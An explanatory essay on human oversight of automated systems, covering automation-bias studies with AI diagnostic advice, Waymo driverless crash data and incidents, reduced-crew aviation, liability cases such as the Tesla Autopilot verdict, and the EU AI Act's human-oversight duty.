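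An explanation can make people more confident in a decision without changing it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question alone, saw the AI's prediction, and then saw an explanation. They were no more accurate after the explanation than after the prediction alone, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. An operator who becomes more confident but no more accurate may stop looking for mistakes sooner.

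Explanations do not always inflate confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which roughly 200 people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence was almost identical in the three groups, between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7. So was the reliance they reported, though this may differ from how much they actually relied on the AI.

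The content of the explanation may matter. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12 per cent. People can check such evidence against the question, but a general account of the AI's reasoning gives them little to check. The paper also cites earlier work in which explanations were more useful when they showed where the AI might fail.

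### Confidence displays and AI courses

A confidence display shows an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, without arguing for the answer. It is useful only if the estimate is accurate. *AI, Take the Wheel* points out that modern neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, are often wrong when their stated confidence is high. The people in its experiment took little notice of the AI's confidence when deciding whether to change their answers.

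*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a better result from a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training each assessed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but the researchers had put clinically significant errors in three of them. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light showing how far to trust each recommendation. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the quality of the diagnoses. The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

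The ratings came from three other language models, so the display worked somewhat like a comparison between independent sensors. It would be less useful if all the models were wrong in the same way, as two frozen sensors were on the Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

Training alone did not prevent bad advice from affecting a similar group of physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Half received correct recommendations for six cases, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six.

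Physicians given correct advice scored 84.9 per cent on average and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably larger. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the AI was optional and that about 70 per cent of each group used it. This is good evidence that trained physicians remain vulnerable to flawed advice, but it cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. To find out, researchers would have to give the same advice to physicians who had not taken the course.

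*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) compared people with and without a lesson about AI. Participants used a chatbot to help them rank items by their usefulness for survival. The lesson did not significantly affect the accuracy of their final rankings, which depended mainly on how accurate their own first rankings were.

A more promising idea is to give doctors the kind of practice that Manzey's laboratory gave its students. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in the treatment of severe infection, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and having doctors make their own assessment before seeing the machine's. The Berlin results are a reason to try such simulations, but they also suggest that the training will work best on the kinds of error that trainees have seen.

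### Why learning systems are harder to teach

An instructor can state the limits of a conventional machine as rules, such as the speed below which a cruise control switches off. There are no comparable rules for when a system that has learned from examples will fail. For example, it may read most X-rays well but make mistakes on images from one hospital, for reasons its developers don't know. An instructor can demonstrate some of its errors, but later errors may differ from these.

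When people don't know what a system can do, they generalise from what they have seen. Someone who can solve difficult equations can usually add up a bill, so a user may expect a chatbot that solves equations to add up a bill too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests teaching people how to correct such expectations. It also notes that users are often unaware that language models can give explanations that are inconsistent or do not reflect how they reached an answer. An operator who studies such explanations may form a detailed but false mental model.

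In the survival experiment, the chatbot tended to repeat people's mistakes, so those who began with more errors got advice with more errors. Such a system may therefore not be an independent check on an operator's judgment.

People could instead check the answer directly, but this is often hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. They therefore rely on it most when their supervision would be most valuable.

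Software updates can also make an operator's accurate mental model wrong overnight. In an invented example, an AI reads equal numbers of two kinds of scan and is right on 95 per cent of the first kind and 60 per cent of the second. A doctor who knows this accepts its answers on the first kind and checks the second, catching every mistake there. Of every 200 scans, five errors get through. An update then makes the AI right on 90 per cent of both kinds. Its total errors fall from 45 to 20, but the doctor still checks only the second kind, so ten errors get through. A more accurate machine can therefore produce worse results if its operator does not know what has changed.

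The 737 MAX had a similar problem without any machine learning. Pilots used to earlier 737s could expect pulling back on the column to stop nose-down trim, but it didn't while MCAS was active. Telling pilots about such a change would help, but they might still act from habit in an emergency.

### Cost, fading and the public

Even effective training takes time. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, students needed two four-hour sessions, including the test, to learn one simulated system and experience a few failures. The Pakistani physicians spent 20 hours on a general AI course. The time required rises quickly if operators have to practise failures of every important function, and practise again after a major update.

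None of these experiments shows how long the benefit lasts. Airlines can make up for any loss by bringing pilots back to the simulator regularly. They can also test pilots against a standard and ground those who fail. A car company has no such control over its customers, who may drive for decades after their only driving test and never read about an update.

The public may also be more likely than people with relevant experience to follow an AI's wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, people recruited online followed wrong suggestions more often than tutors did. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants sometimes disagreed with an AI that was wrong. After reading a text explanation in these cases, people with no experience of AI switched to its wrong answer 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for people with experience.

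This does not show that experience with AI is a general defence. Bar charts misled the experienced group 59 per cent of the time. When the AI was right and they were wrong, experienced participants were also slightly less likely to switch than the others (47.1 per cent compared with 51.0). Experience was not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

A manufacturer can choose a display for pilots, train them to use it and check that they understand it. When it sells to the public, it has to design for a customer who has had no training and may misread the display.

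## Whether removing the operator removes human error

In the strong form of machine control, such as a driverless taxi, the passenger cannot take over and so needs no training to do it. Advocates claim that this prevents errors by drunk, tired or distracted drivers, as well as failed takeovers.

Critics reply that the errors move to other people. Engineers write the software, mechanics maintain the sensors, remote staff assist the cars, and managers decide where the fleet drives. Bainbridge had already warned about designers' errors. Both sides can be right, so the question is whether the errors that remain do less harm than the ones that disappear.

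In more than nine in ten police-reported crashes in the US, driver error is the last failure in the chain of events. But IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* estimated that only about a third of crashes came from mistakes that an automated car would avoid by seeing better and never being incapacitated. Preventing the rest depends on how designers program the car to drive, including how far they put safety ahead of speed.

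### How often driverless taxis crash

Waymo provides most of the evidence, because it runs a large fleet with nobody in the driver's seat and publishes its mileage. The latest peer-reviewed paper it lists is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by its own researchers. They compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with rates of police-reported crashes for human-driven vehicles of the same types, on the same types of road and in the same places.

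Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99), and 91 per cent fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed (76 to 98). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo.

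Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95 per cent, which works out at about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The reduction varies by type of crash:

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
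|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

About half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. An automated car can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often.

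The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study of Waymo's driverless cars is important because Waymo did not conduct it, although it still relies on Waymo's mileage. The researchers read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, NHTSA, and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

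Waymo itself reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco, but for injury crashes and over a longer period. It also weights its human benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and have more crashes. This adjustment is sensible, but it makes the result depend more on Waymo's model.

### What the comparison leaves out

Many driverless taxis are empty when they crash, so they have no passengers to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about 52 per cent of driverless vehicles in the crash reports were unoccupied. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of those involving a driverless vehicle injured somebody, compared with 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44 per cent when only occupied vehicles were counted, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap.

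Waymo's injury figures therefore probably exaggerate how much better its cars drive. But empty seats cannot explain most of the reduction, because crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82 per cent.

Another objection is that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an ordinary mix of vehicles, some of them old. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics think the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly addresses this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), it found that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than those in the latest generation of cars, so the newer cars narrowed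 the gap only slightly.

The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That makes it the right benchmark for judging how driverless taxis affect road safety, since those drivers are on the road. But the comparison doesn't show that a driverless car is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

Fatal crashes are too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so human drivers would have about three or four over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If the expected number is 3.5, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have one or none about 14 per cent of the time. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways,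 while Waymo's cars have mostly driven on city streets.

It may also be hard to judge the automation from a death. *Data*, a news report on robotaxis in Phoenix, describes the one death in Waymo's federal crash reports between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Given the large reduction in serious injuries, Waymo's cars probably also kill fewer people, but a rare software fault could cause deaths that earlier crashes would not predict.

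Federal records contain 797 Waymo crashes in a recent six-month period, but companies have to report much slighter contact than most drivers would. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour.

These results cannot be extended to every driverless taxi. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Jang avoided this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. In reports from all operators, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless vehicles' crashes. However, an operator could match that pattern and still crash more often than human drivers. Jang also used a language model to classify the crashes, and it was correct about 74 per cent of the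 time where he could check it.

### The people behind a driverless car

When a situation is unclear, Waymo's cars send remote staff a question, such as whether a road is closed. The staff can answer or suggest a route, but Waymo says they do not steer the cars and that its software can reject their suggestions. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

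Other companies may use remote staff differently. In its crash reports, General Motors' Cruise, a former Waymo competitor, listed the operator of its driverless cars as "remote", while Waymo lists none. Jang points out that a remote operator may be driving the car, in which case the company has only moved the operator to an office.

People also prepare the operating area and decide when to shrink it. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because the cars needed to handle construction sites better. *Data* found no federal reports of Waymo crashes at freeway construction sites in Phoenix. Managers made that decision before any such crash there had appeared in federal reports, and this kind of supervision does not depend on anyone's reaction time.

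Someone has to collect a car that cannot continue. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party's did. This is surprising because the automated vehicle is usually standing still when another hits it. Jang attributes the difference to companies recovering any vehicle that can no longer drive itself, even if a person could have driven it home.

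### The stopped school buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passings.

The problem was in the software. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* lists the affected versions as those released from 20 August 2025 until the 5 November release. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, and Insurance Journal (2025) reports that all had the update by 17 November.

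A driver who misjudges a school bus endangers the children at that stop, but a mistake in a software release can make every car in the fleet misjudge school buses on the same day. The correction spreads just as quickly, whereas no education campaign could change how all of 3,067 human drivers behave in 12 days.

But The Washington Times (2025) reports that Austin school officials counted at least three more passings after the update. This shows that a company can misjudge its own repair, which is also a human error. The count can't be used to judge whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers, because nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

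A passing in Austin in January 2026 had a different cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car, which had been right to stop, drove past.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and stayed there, adding to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

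Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. The company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

A staff large enough for ordinary demand can still be overwhelmed when many cars ask for help at once. Suppose that 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and that a worker needs 30 seconds to answer. On average, about 25 workers are busy, so a staff of 70 seems more than enough. But if 1,000 cars ask at the same moment, 70 workers can answer only 140 a minute, and the last car waits about seven minutes in the middle of an intersection.

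The mistake was to plan as if cars would request help independently of each other. Human drivers avoid this problem because each one judges the intersection for himself. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This shortens the queue of requests because people check fewer of the cars' decisions, so it is an improvement only if the cars are usually right about dark intersections. Their 7,000 crossings of such intersections are some evidence that they are.

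### Stopping safely, and cars without a steering wheel

When a driverless car cannot continue, it has to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state in which it is unlikely to cause a crash, instead of handing over to a human. It usually does this by parking at the roadside or, failing that, stopping in its lane. This is much easier than driving on, because the car only has to remain in control for a few more seconds.

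Stopping can cause harm. A single car waiting at a dark intersection is a nuisance, but dozens can block an ambulance. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misread the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A driver would probably have realised that she was under the car. The stopping manoeuvre itself harmed her, and the safest action was to stay still.

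Most of Waymo's cars are ordinary models with a steering wheel and pedals. Passengers may not use these controls, even to prevent a crash. Afterwards, a roadside worker or police officer can use them to drive a stranded car away.

Some companies want to remove these controls as well. Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a taxi with no driver's seat. In August 2025 NHTSA exempted the taxi from certain vehicle safety standards so that Zoox could demonstrate it on public roads, and the company opened a free service in Las Vegas the next month. The exemption did not cover commercial service, which required further permission. NHTSA also announced that it would revise standards written for cars with human drivers.

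Without manual controls, nobody can move a stranded car unless its software still works, remote staff can command it, or a tow truck arrives. This is tolerable when one taxi breaks down, but when a power cut strands many cars, nobody can clear the streets the quickest way, by driving the cars away. A company that removes the steering wheel therefore needs a more reliable way to get cars out of traffic, as well as a reliable way to stop them.

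### Why airliners still have two pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed reducing the crew in two steps. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests, and both are at the controls for take-off and landing. In *single-pilot operations*, one pilot flies alone for the whole flight. Both proposals keep a human operator but remove, for part or all of the flight, the colleague who would otherwise check his work or replace him.

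There is a reasonable case for the first step, leaving one pilot in the cockpit during cruise. Long flights already carry extra pilots so that two can stay in the cockpit while others sleep. Little happens for most of the cruise, and a pilot who has slept properly may land more safely than one who has spent the night watching instruments. Airlines would also need fewer pilots.

The European regulator, EASA, commissioned a group led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study flying with one pilot in the cruise. The study, which EASA published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as flying with two. The pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, would have no colleague to catch mistakes, and would sometimes have to leave the seat to use the toilet. The resting pilot could come back, but people are slow and confused just after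 waking. EASA then turned to studying whether more advanced cockpits could reduce these risks in aircraft that still have two pilots at the controls.

Air France 447 had stalled by the time its resting captain returned to the cockpit. Two pilots had been at the controls, so advocates of reduced crews can argue that a second pilot does not always prevent such an error, but a lone pilot who made the same mistake would have had no colleague telling him to descend.

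The basic difficulty is that an airliner cannot pull over if its automation fails. It must keep moving fast enough to avoid a stall, and over an ocean the nearest runway may be hours away. A backup has to fly the aircraft for all that time and then land it, whereas a car's backup has to work only for seconds, because a car becomes safer as it slows down.

Automatic emergency landing may narrow the difference. Garmin sells a system for small aircraft that chooses a runway, informs air traffic control and lands without a pilot's help. It was first used in a real emergency in Colorado in December 2025, when a twin-propeller aircraft lost cabin pressure. The two pilots were conscious and chose to let the system continue.

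Such a system protects against the loss of the pilot, as long as the aircraft itself still works. It helps less when the automation has failed. On Air France 447, a system that needed airspeed readings would have been as badly affected as the autopilot. To replace the last pilot, a manufacturer would need a second automatic system that did not depend on the same sensors or have the same faults as the first.

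### When removal is workable

Removing the operator is much easier when a system can stop safely. In a lift, for example, the brakes hold the car when the power fails, and passengers can usually wait for help. Many metro lines also run without drivers, on tracks closed to other traffic, though somebody still has to evacuate a train that stops in a smoky tunnel. Three Mile Island had no such safe stopping state, because the reactor still had to be cooled after it was shut down.

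A bounded operating area limits how many situations the designers have to foresee. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways while it improves how they handle construction sites, and it can suspend service in a city during a power cut. Private car owners expect to drive anywhere, and an airliner that meets unexpected weather over the Atlantic cannot stop flying. The boundary protects people only if the company notices when conditions inside it change. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo's cars were still inside their operating area, but they faced different driving conditions.

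The company also needs enough data to show that removing the operator has improved safety, which is easier where accidents are fairly common. Waymo could demonstrate a fall in injury crashes because human drivers have several per million miles. Airliners crash so rarely that the same method hardly works. Suppose two-pilot flights have one fatal accident per five million flights. A reduced-crew fleet would have to make about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making two flights a day, would take about 205 years to make that many.

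A regulator would therefore have to approve such flights based largely on simulator trials and calculations of how often each part might fail. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied on this kind of evidence, and on a mistaken assumption about what pilots would do.

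## Who answers for an accident, and what the law requires

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice to the manufacturer instead. The same problem arises when an automated system kills someone.

One side holds that a person must keep control so that somebody can answer for the result. Billings said that pilots needed final authority because they were responsible for the flight. Many opponents of autonomous weapons argue that a person should make the decision to kill because a machine cannot answer for a death. The other side replies that it is unfair to hold operators responsible when they have no real power to act, and that doing so makes nobody safer because the threat of blame cannot help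 them do something impossible.

Both sides think that responsibility and power should go together. They disagree about what to do when an operator has responsibility without power. Designers could give the operator more power, or the law could hold someone else responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for an accident although he had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

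One of her cases is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A later Associated Press story opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that control rooms were often badly designed. But the clogged pipe that started the accident had been causing problems for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Two days before the accident, workers had finished a routine test and left valves closed that blocked a backup water supply. Managers had told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

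The operators made the accident much worse, so calling them a cause was accurate. Elish objects to treating the last people to touch the controls as the main culprits. The term "human error" could include the errors of managers and designers, but she observes that people generally use it to mean operators' errors.

Certification can have the same effect. Under US guidance, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when something goes wrong. On Air France 447 the autopilot disconnected as designed, so by this standard only the crew could have failed. Elish points out that no certificate covers how well the pilot and the autopilot work together.

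Her evidence comes from press coverage of a few well-known accidents, so it shows how blame can fall on operators but not how often it does. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had months to trace the fault to its software before the public heard about it. Operators may be more likely to take the blame when an accident is sudden and public, and when they could see that something was wrong.

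Elish wrote soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software did not recognise the woman, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but police concluded that she had probably been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

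Uber settled with the victim's family within weeks of the crash, so the company paid compensation while the operator took the criminal blame. Asking who is responsible for an accident can mean asking who should pay, who deserves punishment or who can prevent the next one, and the answers may differ.

### Control in name only

Companies often automate a task to remove human error. If the automation then fails, a court may treat the operator's failure to switch it off as another human error. How reasonable this is depends on whether the operator could tell from the available information that the automation was failing, and could then take control and recover in time. During the first dive of Qantas flight 72, the pilots effectively could not take control and recover in time.

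Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence crews are often in a similar position. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied failures in which four of them brought down civilian or friendly aircraft, including the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns. They concluded that machines had taken over so much of the work, and did it so fast, that human control had become meaningless in some decisions. Operators had moved from active control to supervision, a role they called "minimal but impossibly complex".

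Bode and Watts also worry about the precedent set by existing air defences. Governments discussing autonomous weapons have tended to treat these systems as acceptable because a person supervises them. If that person has little real control, the discussion starts from a low standard. They say meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice and stop the attack. Bode and Watts consider strict training necessary but "not a panacea".

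These conditions are sensible, though we cannot tell from shootdowns alone how often crews fail to meet them. They also don't cover what a ship should do about a missile that arrives too fast for anyone to question the machine. Bode and Watts treat the conditions as strict limits on the design of autonomous weapons, which could mean giving up some defences that work.

Outside the military, the usual assurance is that a system has a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how green its products are. They argue that it makes a system sound safe but leaves out what the person sees, when he can step in and whether stepping in changes anything. They cite the researcher Ben Green's argument that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the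 harm.

A company can gain a legal advantage by adding a person who does very little. Under EU data protection law, some rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may avoid granting them by having an employee approve each result. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023. It ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

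*Humanwashing* is a short conceptual paper and does not measure how common the practice is. The researchers plan to survey people who are supposed to check AI decisions and ask, among other things, how often they override them. A low override rate would not prove that the checks were meaningless, since the machine might usually be right. The researchers would also need to know how many of the machine's errors went uncorrected.

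### When there is no operator to blame

Removing human operators keeps them from becoming scapegoats, but it may leave nobody accountable. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because society cannot hold a machine accountable in a way that serves justice. A driver who runs a red light has clearly done something wrong, but when software does it, hundreds of engineers may have contributed, and perhaps none of them was careless.

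Making the manufacturer liable for damages is more useful than making the driver liable, because the manufacturer can change the design of every car it sells, while a driver can only promise to be more careful. But a victim may have to prove that a defect in the software caused the harm, and only the manufacturer fully understands the software. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability to make such claims easier, then withdrew it in 2025. Wilson and colleagues note that critics had already complained that it put commercial secrets ahead of claimants' interests and left causation very hard to prove. A separate EU law treats software as a product and, for products sold from December 2026, lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

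### The Tesla verdict

An American case shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver was plainly at fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

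Tesla had a strong case against McGee. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that McGee would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. At 62 miles an hour, his speed, that is about 11 seconds. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but he had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator. About a minute before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake. McGee accepted that it was his job to watch the road and stop at signs.

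The order also describes the case against Tesla. According to the owner's manual, automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on two-lane country roads like this one. The car detected the stop sign, the parked Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not brake or sound an alert. Autopilot switched off about 1.65 seconds before impact, with only a visual warning. Drivers need an average of 2.7 seconds to take over, even when they hear a request to do so.

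Tesla also had reason to know that McGee was not paying attention. In three months, the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. The judge cited this expectation when she ruled that his admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

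In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. CBT News puts the total award at $329 million, including $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The remaining $129 million was compensation. Tesla owed 33 per cent of the compensation, about $42.6 million, plus the punitive damages, for a total of roughly $243 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims.

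In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. *Tesla Can't Escape $243M Autopilot Crash Verdict* (Bolado, 2026) reports that she found the evidence "more than supports" the jury's conclusion that Autopilot contributed to the crash. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (Electrek) describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla urged the court to vacate the verdict and blamed the driver's recklessness, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

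The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to monitor the driver, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The first and third changes would have given the machine more authority, the second would have helped enforce the driver's duty to watch, and none would have given the driver more control. A verdict that holds a manufacturer liable for a driver's misuse may therefore encourage manufacturers to restrict drivers.

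*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which also represents insurers and technology companies, argues that such verdicts will discourage safety technology. It says that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the manufacturer made it. On this view, Tesla is being held liable for offering some assistance when it could have offered none. The brief also warns that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane could respond to false alarms and be hit from behind.

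The false-alarm objection is serious, because more sensitive braking would also stop cars more often when there is no hazard. It does not apply to blocking Autopilot on roads where Tesla's own manual said drivers should not use it. That restriction would have been a hard limit with a simple trigger. Even the plaintiffs' experts conceded that it would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and he might have dropped his phone in any car. The argument that he would have watched the road without Autopilot is plausible but impossible to prove.

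The verdict also helps drivers less than bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. In most states, a driver who is 67 per cent at fault collects nothing, so Tesla would have owed nothing under the same division of blame if McGee had been the only victim. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

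It is too early to say whether the verdict has made cars safer. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had already changed Autopilot's warnings in the 2023 recall. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* cites a report that Tesla has settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits since the verdict. Settlements compensate victims, but they usually reveal less about what went wrong than a trial does.

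### The EU's duty of human oversight

Courts assign responsibility after an accident, while regulators can require a particular kind of control beforehand. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants. The basic duty, according to INNOQ's unofficial copy of *Article 14*, is that developers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use.

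The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the overseer be able to interpret the system's output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The developer must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

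This is the weak form of human control combined with training. It is better than a bare right of veto, because an overseer who understands the output has some chance of using the veto well. But awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent the bias. An overseer could know about it and still follow a wrong answer.

Developers must document their assessment of the oversight measures, but Article 14 does not specify what share of the machine's errors a person must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers checklists that ask, for example, whether overseers are adequately trained and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are simple to apply but may not show that the oversight reduces risk. A better test would give overseers a realistic mixture of right and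 wrong outputs and measure how many of each they reject. These are d and f in the veto calculation, and both are needed to tell whether the person makes the system safer.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on security cameras. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second person may catch a mistake the first one missed, although both may be looking at the same misleading image.

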